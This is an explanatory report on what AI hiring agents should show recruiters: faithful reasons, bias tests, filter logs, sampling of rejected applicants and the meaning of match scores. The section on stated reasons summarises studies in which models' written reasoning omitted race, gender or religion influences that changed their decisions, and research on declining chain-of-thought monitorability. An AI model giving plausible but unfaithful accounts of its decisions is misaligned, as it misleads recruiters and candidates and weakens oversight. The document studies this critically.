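- Did the agent find a real difference between the 20th and 21st candidates?

The answers should include "You can't tell", because recruiters also need to recognise what they can't conclude from the screen. A comparison group that sees only the ranked list would show whether the disclosure helped or people just improved with practice. The results for each question matter more than the average, since a recruiter who gets three out of four right may still be wrong about the filters.

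Asking recruiters whether they like an explanation can't replace testing whether they understand it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations increased trust and overreliance. People who scored higher on an objective test of which features mattered performed better with the AI, but this correlation may only mean that careful people do well at both the test and the task.

Passing a comprehension test doesn't guarantee good decisions. Mishra and colleagues excluded anyone who twice failed a short test on the task and the AI's advice, but the people who passed still followed most of the wrong advice. A vendor needs a second test, in which recruiters review a shortlist with some deliberately wrong recommendations. The vendor should count both the errors they correct and the good recommendations they reject.

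The hospital is too small to run this test properly. Even with 240 participants making 16 decisions each, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 3.7 percentage points or more. A vendor with thousands of customers could recruit enough people and repeat the test whenever it changes the screen or the model behind it.

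## Do the agent's stated reasons match what drove the ranking?

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output. Suppose the hospital's agent ranks an analyst 12th and gives SQL and six years of experience as its reasons. The recruiter finds both on the CV, but this doesn't tell her whether they put the analyst 12th. The agent could have given the same reasons even if the analyst's name or university had determined the rank.

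*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which cite a factor that had no influence, from incomplete ones, which omit one that had influence. A recruiter can catch some unsound reasons, such as the non-existent "better formatting" that Castleman and colleagues found, by reading the CVs. Incomplete reasons are harder to catch because everything in them may be correct.

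### Why a plausible reason may not be the cause

A language model generates a word or part of a word at a time, based on the text so far. When someone asks it to justify an existing ranking, that text includes the CV and the rank, and the model generates a justification that fits both. Nothing makes it use the calculations that produced the rank. Keita and colleagues similarly argue that a model writes a rationale because someone requested one, so the text doesn't document how the model reached its decision. In their experiment, the salary estimate and the rationale came from separate requests, and neither request included the other's result, so the rationale could not have been a report on the estimate.

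Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model reads it while writing the answer. But the model can also read the name at the top of the CV and use it in the ranking without mentioning it.

### Changing one detail

The basic test for an incomplete reason is to change one detail and nothing else. To learn whether gender affected the analyst in 12th place, the hospital would:

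1. Run the ranking several times on the original CV, to see how much the position moves by itself.
2. Change the first name and pronouns, and run it the same number of times.
3. Compare the two sets of positions.
4. If the new name moved the analyst by more than the reruns did, check whether the written reasons mention the name or gender.

The agent's stated reasons are incomplete if they omit something that drove the ranking. If changing the analyst's gender never moved their position, the hospital has learned that gender made little difference to this analyst's ranking. It hasn't learned whether the agent would disclose gender's influence, because there was none to report.

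If an agent's decision changes once after a candidate's name is changed, that is weak evidence that the name affected the decision, because it might also have changed if the agent were rerun on the same input. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which studied a model that judges other models' answers, found that an unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only about a point.

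Over many résumés, random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so researchers look for an imbalance. If n₁ résumés get an interview only under the first name and n₂ only under the second, then:

z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

With 1,000 résumés, 60 changes one way and 30 the other, the gap is 3 percentage points (z ≈ 3.2). If changes in either direction were equally likely, an imbalance at least that large would occur less than once in 500 times.

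Recruiters can also run the test in reverse. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer quiz questions by choosing among short profiles, for example of films. When a model rejected an option because its profile lacked some fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In one of three designs, the models switched to the rejected option more often than they did after an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The other two designs showed no clear effect. If the agent ranked an analyst low for lacking SQL, the hospital could add a line about SQL to a copy of the CV and see whether the rank improves.

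### Biases missing from the written reasons

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no gap between groups. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as text from the company's careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

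Karvonen and Marks searched the models' justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where its interview rate was 10–11% higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity for 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned this. Some of the 63 changes may have been random, but random changes wouldn't consistently favour the same groups.

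Karvonen and Marks also looked inside four open-weight models. Using a separate set of prompts, they located the internal values that track race and gender, then neutralised them. The gaps shrank to below 2.5 points, which is good evidence that the models had been using this information.

Writing out reasons sometimes changed the decision. With text from Meta's careers page, three leading models had racial gaps of 6–9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned with the top-10% instruction. Asking for reasons might therefore make an employer's decisions fairer, even if the reasons don't reveal the bias that remains.

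These tests looked only for biases the researchers already suspected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search. One model reads a sample of applications and proposes details that might affect decisions. The system then tests each detail on paired versions of applications that differ in that detail. It reports a bias as unmentioned if the detail significantly shifts decisions and the tested model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

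In 1,336 hiring cases, five of the seven models had an unmentioned preference for women, and five had one for candidates with Black-associated names or affiliations. The effects ranged from about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job description didn't mention languages.

The clearest example comes from the study's loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two that were identical except for a sentence about religion. It rejected one and gave the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these decisions would find the figure correct and the argument reasonable.

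Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. However, the study counts a detail as mentioned even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant, so a model could pass by denying a real influence. The method also misses any bias that no human or AI proposes testing for.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and several newer ones show little or no bias linked to names. That is an improvement in their decisions, but it doesn't show that their stated reasons are more faithful.

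### What newer reasoning models report

The latest general evidence suggests that agents may be especially likely to leave influences on their answers out of their stated reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They planted clues to a person's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned. Some clues summarized the preference plainly, and others were raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer it. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

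All 15 models recorded the user's preference less often when the clue to it came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. Models followed the preference without recording it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. A recruiting agent usually works under both conditions, because it retrieves CVs and past hiring decisions with tools and draws its own conclusions from them. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models but widened it in four. However, the questions were not about hiring, and following a user's preference can be appropriate.

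Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two employees who might leave their company. Other models acted as the observers. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

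gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of an observer's prediction errors that the explanations eliminate, so an improvement from 70% to 77.5% accuracy is a gain of 25%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11–37%. They also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, so they seem to reflect some real self-knowledge. But 5–15% of them were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction.

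These results are compatible with the hiring experiments. An explanation that cites SQL and experience could help predict most of the hospital's rankings and still omit the candidate's name, even if the name changes three decisions in a hundred. A recruiter could reasonably use the explanation to learn the agent's main criteria, but not to rule out a small bias. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also cautions buyers that improvements on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another.

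Written reasoning may also become less informative. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

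### What the agent could offer instead

| What the recruiter gets | What it establishes | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations from the CV | The candidate's material contains the evidence | Whether that evidence affected the rank, and what the agent left out |
| Scores combined by a visible rule | How the separate scores produced the rank | Why the model gave each score |
| Repeated runs | Whether the rank is stable | Whether a stable rank is right |
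| A rerun with a detail changed or removed | Whether that detail mattered for this candidate | Every detail that nobody tested |

Quotations are the easiest reasons for a recruiter to check. Zhao and Wei recommend splitting an explanation into single claims, linking each to its source passage, and checking for completeness as well as accuracy. Claims that something is missing need a different check, because there is nothing to quote. In Rastogi's experiment, about 32% of the specific complaints about missing facts were wrong because the profile contained the fact. If the agent reports "no SQL", the recruiter should be able to search the whole CV with one click.

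The choice of quotations can also be slanted. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing only the name on a résumé can change how a model's summary frames the candidate, and that this makes later hiring decisions less stable.

If recruiters can see the scoring rule, they have a true account of at least one step in the ranking. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a system that matches people with jobs by scoring six factors from 0 to 1, multiplying each score by a published weight and adding the results. A language model then turns the scores into prose but can't change them. For the hospital, the weights might be 0.5 for SQL, 0.3 for analyst experience and 0.2 for health-sector experience. An analyst who scores 1, 0.8 and 0 on these gets a total of 0.74. The recruiter can calculate for herself that full marks for health-sector experience would raise the total to 0.94.

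But if a language model supplied the 0.8, a name could have influenced it. The hospital can reduce this risk by having the model judge each requirement separately, using only the relevant passages and not the name. Scoring each candidate alone also helps because, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* points out, a score given to one candidate without showing the model a rival can't depend on which of them came first.

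Repeating a ranking with nothing changed can show that a stated reason doesn't explain the result. Suppose the agent shortlists 20 candidates, ranks one analyst 20th and another 21st, and gives the first analyst's "stronger reporting experience" as the reason. If the two swap places in four of ten repeated runs, that reason can't explain why the first analyst made the shortlist this time, because both analysts' experience was the same in every run.

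Clear criteria make scores more stable, but scores can still change from one run to the next. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that graded 435 exam papers four times using explicit yes-or-no criteria. Two runs gave a paper the same total 67.5% of the time, and 49% of papers got the same total in all four. On a shortlist, a one-point difference could decide who gets the last place.

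A stable ranking can still be inaccurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each model marking essays had its own consistent bias, so repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". The hospital could run a biased ranking a hundred times and get the same 20 names.

The agent can also run the change-one-detail test itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model decisions about people, such as whether to promote someone, with and without the person's race and gender. They also asked each model to estimate how it would have answered without that information. The estimates were further from the answers the models actually gave without race and gender than the answers they gave with them, more than twice as far for GPT-4.1. An agent's claim that "this candidate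 would have ranked 12th under any name" is therefore a guess unless the agent has rerun the ranking with the name changed.

Letting the model send a version without race or gender to a fresh copy of itself removed the significant group differences, and both models mostly accepted the copy's answer. But when left to do this on their own, the models used the copy in at most 35% of cases, and the text they sent sometimes still contained "he" or "she". In a second experiment, on personal disputes, they were less willing to accept the copy's answer when it went against the user. An agent could defer in the same way to a recruiter who has already praised a candidate, so the recruiter should see the copy's blind result as well as the agent's final answer.

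The average result of such tests can hide a large effect on an individual candidate. Roy and colleagues found no significant link between surnames and scores overall, but some individual scores changed sharply when the name was changed. Testing every detail for all 700 analysts would take a great many runs. The hospital could start with the people just above and below the cutoff, where a small influence is most likely to change the outcome.

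### Is an unfaithful reason worse than none?

The argument for withholding unfaithful reasons is that they make recruiters trust the agent more without informing them better. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning. If a recruiting agent's reasoning omits what drove its ranking, that extra agreement is misplaced. A recruiter who saw only the rank would at least know she had no explanation for it.

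However, the recruiter mostly wants to know whether the analyst can do the job. A passage describing three years of SQL work is evidence of that, no matter how the agent chose it. If the agent withheld the passage, she would have less information and more to read.

The second argument is convincing about whether a candidate is qualified, but much less so about why one qualified candidate ranks above another. The two loan decisions show that a model can use the same fact to justify opposite results. To defend a comparison, the agent would have to apply the same criteria to both candidates and show the recruiter the evidence for each. A phrase like "strong overall fit" gives her nothing to check and is probably worse than no reason. Specific evidence is worth showing, as long as the screen presents it as evidence about the candidate and not as the cause of the rank.

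Human recruiters also give reasons that didn't cause their decisions. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight in which people failed to estimate what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when they were instructed or given incentives to ignore it. A recruiter who says a candidate's name made no difference may sincerely believe it and still be wrong. None of the experiments on models' reasons had recruiters explain the same decisions, so they can't show that models' reasons are less faithful than people's. A fair comparison would give recruiters and models the same altered résumés and examine the reasons each gave.

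In practice, a model is easier to test than a recruiter. The hospital can rerun the same CV under another name on a fresh copy of the agent, which has no record of the first version. A recruiter would remember it, so, as Christian and Mazor point out, nobody can establish that a single human decision was biased in this way. The hospital can therefore reasonably ask for more proof from the agent than from its recruiter. It also has more reason to, because a model's unreported preference can recur at every employer that uses the model.

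## What should the recruiter see about criteria, filters and rejected candidates?

A shortlist can look good to a professional even when the search missed almost all the relevant candidates. In *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing*, 30 headhunters compared the lists that TalentScout and several other systems returned for the same requests. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose language model, came third in their comparison, although it had found only 6–7% of the relevant people. Its list was short and focused, and the headhunters could not see who was missing.

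To judge coverage, the recruiter needs information about the whole search, ideally while she can still change it. Little of what follows has been through a trial with recruiters:

| When | What the agent shows | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | How it read the brief | Clarifying questions tested with a simulated user |
| After filtering | How many people each rule removed, and why | Design argument |
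| After an outside search | Which sources it searched and which it couldn't | Effect of sources measured, disclosure untested |
| After ranking | Weights, cut-off and near-misses | Prototype shown to a focus group |
| Before the pool closes | A random sample of rejected applicants | Arithmetic only |

### How the agent read the brief

Suppose the hospital's brief includes the line "Ideally, you will have worked in a hospital." An agent that turns the brief into search fields might keep "hospital experience" but drop "ideally". If the search treats every field as mandatory, the preference becomes a filter. Say 700 applicants pass the other filters, and 180 of them have worked in a hospital. The new filter removes the other 520, and the agent picks its shortlist of 20 from the 180. Everyone on the shortlist has hospital experience, so the recruiter will probably think the search went well.

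She could catch the mistake beforehand if the agent listed each criterion beside the words it came from:

- **Required:** SQL ("strong SQL skills").
- **Preferred:** hospital experience ("ideally").
- **Inferred:** three years as an analyst. The brief doesn't mention this, and the agent took it from the last two people the hospital hired.
- **Unclear:** how often the analyst must be on site. The brief says only "hybrid".

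The criteria that the agent infers need the closest look because nobody asked for them. According to Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn's Talent Solution*, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant bases the qualifications it proposes partly on "company knowledge". ERE Weekly reports that recruiters can also designate a "perfect" candidate. The agent must then guess which of that person's characteristics matter.

Stated requirements deserve some doubt too. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Only 21% reported that all their recent hires for high-skilled jobs had met every requirement in the posting. Many employers reuse old job descriptions and add to them, so "nice to have" items pile up among the real requirements. The agent can't tell which requirements the hospital would waive, but it could show how many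 applicants each one would exclude. A recruiter is less likely to approve a "hospital experience" filter by accident if the agent shows that it removes 520 of 700 applicants.

An agent can ask the recruiter about unclear parts of the brief. TalentScout asks at most four questions, one at a time, on topics such as location, pay and experience, then asks the user to confirm the request before it searches. If the user doesn't specify how many people to find, it assumes 20, so the length of a shortlist can also be an inferred criterion.

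To test the questions, the researchers took 40 requests with about six requirements each and hid a random half of the requirements. The system recovered 13.8% of the hidden requirements after reading the shortened request once, and 67.5% after the questions. The gain was largest for location, where recovery rose from 0% to 75%.

A language model played the user and answered truthfully from the full request, which is easier than questioning a hiring manager who hasn't decided what they want. The share of all requirements captured, both hidden and stated, rose only from 29% to 41%. About half were hidden, so the system seems to have missed some that the request stated outright. The recruiter should therefore confirm the complete list, including the requirements she didn't have to clarify.

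### What each filter removed

In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 88% of employers with recruitment software said it at least sometimes filters out qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs because they don't match the exact criteria. Almost half screened out anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history, whatever the reason. The survey dates from early 2020, but automation has spread since. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys in which 43% of US organisations used AI for HR tasks in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier.

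Filters that each work fairly well can also reject many qualified applicants when combined. If four filters each pass 90% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent, only about 66% get through all four. WorkingNation quotes Fuller's estimate that filters together drop people who are "80%, 90% of the way home to being qualified".

Zhao and Wei want systems to show each filter's state, its source and the policy for overriding it, separately from any score. For the hospital's 300 rejected applicants, assuming the agent kept hospital experience as a preference, the log might look like this:

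| Rule | Who set it | Failed it | Failed only this rule | CV silent | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to work | Hospital policy | 40 | 25 | 6 | Ask the six; the recruiter can't waive the rule |
| SQL | Hiring manager's brief | 160 | 120 | 160 | Accept related product names, or ask |
| On site two days a week | Recruiter, answering the agent's question | 90 | 60 | 0 | Change the distance |
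| No career break over six months | Copied from an earlier vacancy | 70 | 35 | 0 | Delete the rule |

The failures add up to 360 because 60 people failed two rules. If the agent counted each person only under the first rule they failed, the counts would depend on the order in which it applied the rules. The number who failed only a given rule is more useful, because that is how many people would return if the recruiter dropped it. Dropping the career-break rule would bring back 35 people, not 70. The agent should then rank those 35 with everyone else, because adding them to the bottom of the list would leave them rejected in practice.

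The second column matters because people tend to leave a rule alone if they think somebody chose it, and nobody chose the career-break rule for this vacancy. A plain list of rules can also expose filters that shouldn't exist. Zhao and Wei report that the UK's data protection regulator found filters on protected characteristics, among other problems, when it audited providers of recruitment AI. The same log could include pass rates for each group, and the hospital could keep it as a record of the search.

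Human screening rarely leaves a log like this. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a firm whose recruiters reject 95% of applicants at the first résumé review, quickly and on limited information. Recruiters would get through far fewer applications if they had to write down a reason for each rejection, but an agent can count its own rejections with almost no extra work.

None of these studies tests whether recruiters find more mistakes when they see a filter log. The surveys show that employers recognise the problem, which is weaker support for providing the log.

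### When a missing answer counts as a no

Six applicants failed the right-to-work rule because their CVs don't mention the subject. If the agent reported only a total of 40, the recruiter couldn't tell them apart from the 34 who don't have the right to work. Search tools can also treat missing information as a failure to qualify. McGlauflin (2023) described how a recruiter could tell LinkedIn's AI search to include only candidates "open to work". The tool then removed everyone who had not selected that setting, including people who would have welcomed a call.

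Zhao and Wei want the agent to mark such cases "unknown" and request the missing fact, for instance by asking the candidate to confirm a location or prove a certification. That works well for the six. It's harder for SQL, where all 160 candidates were rejected because their CVs didn't mention it. Candidates almost never write on a CV that they can't use SQL, so if the agent passed every CV that didn't mention it, the filter would remove nobody.

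The hospital could ask all 160 a short question about the databases they have used. A "yes" to "Do you know SQL?" would be weak evidence, because many applicants in the experiments by Aka and colleagues listed a skill and then got the lowest rating for it. The hospital could instead let the CVs that don't mention SQL through to the ranking, where other evidence of analytical work can count in the candidates' favour. Either way, the recruiter should know that the agent found no mention of SQL, which doesn't show that the candidates lack the skill.

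### Where the agent searched

If the hospital also looks for people who haven't applied, the choice of sources acts as another filter. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* describes a search for machine-learning engineers moving into biotech research. TalentScout returned 46 people, a web agent built on a GPT model returned five, and no one appeared in both lists. Across all 691 requests, 90% of the people TalentScout returned did not appear in the results of any of the 20 other systems. That figure is an upper limit, because the comparison counts a person listed under two spellings as two people.

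The researchers attribute much of the difference to sources. Systems that searched only the web took nearly all their evidence from LinkedIn, while TalentScout also used academic profiles and code-sharing sites. In a trial on 100 requests, TalentScout found 7.6 fewer people per request when it searched only the web. When it searched only its private index, it found anyone for just 56% of the requests. More names don't mean better candidates, but a recruiter who knows that the agent searched only LinkedIn can look elsewhere for people with sparse LinkedIn profiles.

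The agent should also list the sources it couldn't open and give its reason for stopping. TalentScout's instructions tell it to change strategy after about 50 unsuccessful tool calls, narrow the search at 80, and halt and report at 100. "No suitable candidates found" could mean that few exist or that the agent reached its limit, and the recruiter would respond differently to each.

### Weights, cut-off and near-misses

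Under the weights used earlier (0.5 for SQL, 0.3 for analyst experience and 0.2 for hospital experience), analyst A scored 1, 0.8 and 0, a total of 0.74. Suppose analyst B scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, a total of 0.72. If A is 20th and B is 21st, only A makes the shortlist. But if hospital experience counted for 0.3 and SQL for 0.4, B would lead 0.71 to 0.64.

Somebody had to decide how much weight to give a criterion marked "ideally", and that decision determined who got the last place on the shortlist. The recruiter can question the decision if she sees the weights, the cut-off and the candidates just below the cut-off. The weights alone may not help, since general descriptions of the ranking criteria lowered HR managers' scores in Kalff and Simbeck's comprehension test. Showing candidates A and B side by side gives her a specific example of how the weights affect the result.

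An agent that uses a language model to rank a whole batch of CVs may have no weights to show. If so, it should state that it has no fixed formula and show how stable the ranking is instead.

Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, built a prototype that does this for the screening tool on a widely used hiring platform. It hides random parts of a candidate's profile, scores what is left, and repeats this to get a range of scores. It then draws one score per candidate at random, ranks everyone, and repeats that many times too. If candidate i takes rank j with probability pᵢⱼ, the expected rank is:

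E(rank of i) = Σⱼ j × pᵢⱼ

With pools of 1,000 candidates and a shortlist of 50, most candidates' possible ranks overlapped so much that the researchers call those candidates indistinguishable. The top candidates formed clusters. Across 16 job postings, the ordinary list was compared with the list by expected rank, and typically about 15% of all the names on the two lists appeared on both. If each list had 50 names, they shared about 13.

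This probably overstates how arbitrary the ordinary list is. Hiding parts of a profile removes real evidence, so some candidates moved because the tool had less information about them. The researchers could check their method only on artificial data with a known correct order. On that data, expected rank came closer to the correct order than a single noisy score did.

The prototype gives recruiters a second table listing candidates whose rank is especially uncertain. When the team showed it to 30 recruiters, HR professionals and policymakers, one participant warned that readers might blame the candidate for the AI's uncertainty. The researchers suggest merging the two tables. The hospital could use a single list with a line after 20th place, the next ten names below it, and a note that the order around the line is unstable. This would avoid a separate table of "uncertain" people. The focus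 group didn't measure whether any of these designs leads to better choices.

### A random sample of the rejected

Near-misses come from the 700 who passed the filters, so they reveal nothing about the other 300. Suppose the filters wrongly removed 15 of those: the ten analysts who know SQL but name only a database product, and five people who have the right to work but didn't mention it. The recruiter reads 30 of the 300 CVs, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 15 is among them is:

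1 − C(285, 30) / C(300, 30) ≈ 0.80

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The fraction is the chance that all 30 come from the 285 whom the filters removed correctly. The chance falls quickly with smaller samples or rarer errors:

| CVs read | 15 wrong removals | 5 wrong removals | 1 wrong removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 16% | 3% |
| 20 | 65% | 29% | 7% |
| 30 | 80% | 41% | 10% |
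| 60 | 97% | 68% | 20% |

With five errors, she would have to read 135 CVs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling therefore helps find common mistakes but does little to protect any individual applicant.

To spot one of the ten analysts from a CV, the recruiter also has to know that people query that database product with SQL. If she has a 50% chance of recognising each wrong removal, the chance that she notices at least one falls from 80% to about 54%. Seeing the label "no SQL" on a CV may also incline her to agree with the agent, so she should judge the CV before she sees the reason. For technical requirements, one of the hospital's own analysts would be better at checking these CVs.

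Once the recruiter sees that the filter missed a product name, she can correct the rule and recover all ten candidates instead of just one. A sample with no wrong removals is less informative. Even if she reviews 30 CVs correctly and finds none, there could still be as many as 27 among the 300, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The recruiter can use the filter log to choose a sample that is more likely to reveal errors. A random 30 from all 300 has a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten SQL analysts, while a random 30 from the 160 who failed the SQL rule has an 88% chance. She can also ask the six people whose CVs don't mention the right to work whether they have it. But a targeted sample reveals errors only where she already suspects them, so some of the 30 should still come from the whole group.

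Sampling also doesn't test whether the rules are appropriate. Everyone who failed the career-break rule may have had a career break, but the recruiter can question whether that should disqualify an analyst as soon as she sees the log.

### Time, secrecy and gaming

Checking a sample of thirty CVs takes half an hour at a minute each. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, recruiters at Jobindex looked at a median of 84 CVs per session, so the sample would add more than a third to a typical job. Participants in Nair and colleagues' focus group said hiring decisions were already short of time. Answering clarifying questions takes time too. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that by the time she had typed two paragraphs of instructions for ChatGPT, she could have done the task herself.

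The hospital can save time by sampling once for each set of filters and again only when a filter changes. Half an hour is also much less than it would take to read every rejected application. It is harder to say whether the recruiter should spend that half hour on the shortlist instead. Zhao and Wei propose testing their own scheme for handing cases to a human, which includes showing the pool and the filters, against ordinary review with the same amount of human time. Without such a trial, the argument for sampling is that a recruiter can't discover a bad filter by looking only at the 20 shortlisted people, however carefully.

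*Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) argues that hiring-software companies use trade secret law to avoid accountability. Trade secrecy is a weak objection to disclosing most of the items here, because the brief and the filters belong to the hospital, and a count of 160 rejections reveals nothing about how a vendor built its model. Vendors have a better claim over ranking weights and the contents of a private index. They could name the kinds of source they searched without listing the contents, and let the recruiter test a different weight without publishing the formula, although a competitor could work out much of the formula from enough such tests.

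Candidates could exploit the criteria if they learned them. Details disclosed only to recruiters can still leak, and the job advertisement contains most of the criteria anyway. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that applicants already use AI to match their résumés to job descriptions, so closely that some recruiters now treat a perfect match as a warning sign. Keeping the SQL filter secret wouldn't stop this, and the filter is a bad test of skill even if it stays secret, because anyone can pass it by adding one word. Secrecy would mainly hurt the ten analysts who described their work accurately but didn't guess which word the filter required.

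The risk is greater when the recruiter works for an outside agency and earns money by placing candidates. One recruiter described colleagues who use AI to edit candidates' résumés before sending them to employers, which backfires at the interview. An agency recruiter who knew the hospital's exact weights and cut-off could tailor every résumé to them. The hospital could reasonably give agencies the criteria and the reasons for rejections, but keep the weights and cut-off for its own staff.

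## What should the recruiter see about each recommended candidate?

Even if the search and the filters worked well, the hospital's recruiter still has 20 people to judge. For the analyst in 12th place, the agent could show her "92% match". It could also show her this (the details are invented):

| Criterion | Verdict | Passage | Source and date | To verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL (required) | Supported | "Wrote SQL queries for weekly stock reports" | CV, job held 2020–22 | Does the candidate still use SQL? |
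| Right to work (required) | Supported | Answered "yes" | Application form, November 2026 | Documents, before any offer |
| Three years as an analyst (inferred from past hires, approved by the recruiter) | Supported | Two analyst jobs; the agent adds them up to six years | CV, 2020 to present | The dates |
| Hospital experience (preferred) | Unknown | "Analysed patient survey data for a research agency" | CV, 2022 to present | Was the work for a hospital? |
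| Start by January (preferred, not scored) | Contradicted | "Notice period: three months" | Application form, November 2026 | Can the hospital wait? |

The agent made two inferences about this candidate. It reached the six years by addition, which the recruiter can check in seconds. The link between patient surveys and hospitals is a guess, and the table should mark it as one. *CreateScore* (Roy, 2026, not the Roy who tested models on Indian jobs) sorted evidence in 200 synthetic CVs into "hit", "inferred" and "miss", and gave an inferred skill the same points as one the CV stated. For experience with cloud platforms, 60 of the 79 positive verdicts were inferred, but a recruiter who saw 79 identical ticks would not know that most were based on indirect evidence.

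The dates matter because software may not factor them in. Workday's *Candidate Skills Match* (2023) describes a score that leaves out both how recently a candidate acquired a skill and how long they used it. With such a score, someone who last wrote SQL ten years ago could match as well as someone who writes it every day.

Some products already come close to this table. Hireology's *AI Match*, the manual for a feature still in beta, describes marking up to ten criteria per job as Found, Missing or Unclear. The recruiter can click on a quotation to open the document at that passage, and can override the verdict. But "Missing" means only that the AI found no evidence, and "Unclear" covers both partial and conflicting evidence, so there is no separate label for criteria that the evidence contradicts. The product also sorts candidates by how many criteria they match, which could put someone with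 four minor skills above someone with the three that matter most.

In August 2026, Workday (2026) announced a similar display for its HiredScore grades, with an explanation for each requirement and pointers to the relevant parts of the CV. Its release note describes requirements as met or not met. Candidates who meet the basic qualifications get an A or B, and the others get a C or D. If the software marks a requirement as "not met" because the CV doesn't mention it, one omission could lower a candidate's grade by two letters.

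Quotations work less well for criteria such as potential. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes recruitment in Japan, where employers often use applicants' answers to open questions to judge their growth potential, motivation and fit. Its scoring takes into account whether an applicant supports a claimed strength with a suitable episode. The agent can quote the episode, but whether it demonstrates potential is a matter of opinion, so the agent should mark that row as a judgement for the recruiter.

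### What "92% match" can mean

Under the hospital's weights (0.5 for SQL, 0.3 for analyst experience, 0.2 for hospital experience), the analyst in 12th place gets full marks for the first two. Suppose the agent gives 0.6 for hospital experience because of the patient surveys:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92

Twelve points of the candidate's 92% score come from a guess about whether the work was for a hospital. One phone call would settle the question, and the score would then rise to 100% if it was or fall to 80% if it wasn't. Another analyst could also score 92% with full marks for both kinds of experience and 0.84 for SQL, and the recruiter would have quite different questions for that person.

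Other vendors' scores measure different things. Oracle documents a score for matching employees to jobs that averages text similarities. If a job requires two skills and an employee has one of them, that skill scores 1. If they have "analytical thinking" instead of the other, "data science", that scores 0.3, and the average is 0.65. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so 0.65 is equivalent to about 83 on a scale from 0 to 100. Cooper's *Applicant Match 2.0*, a guide to another product, describes a score that also acts as a hard filter. Anyone outside the chosen location radius automatically gets 0%, however good their skills.

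None of these numbers is the chance that the candidate will do the job well. Recruiters can use them to rank applicants for one vacancy if the software scored everyone with the same formula. A candidate's score for one vacancy doesn't apply to others. Eightfold (2025) states that its match score, which runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, changes with the job and is not a rating of the candidate alone.

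A developer can give each score a fixed meaning in words. *An Efficient Long-Context Ranking Architecture With Calibrated LLM Distillation* (2026) describes instructions that define each score for a model. In these instructions, a score of 0.4 is labelled a "moderate match" but means the person would probably not be able to do the job. A recruiter who saw only "40%, moderate match" might well arrange an interview.

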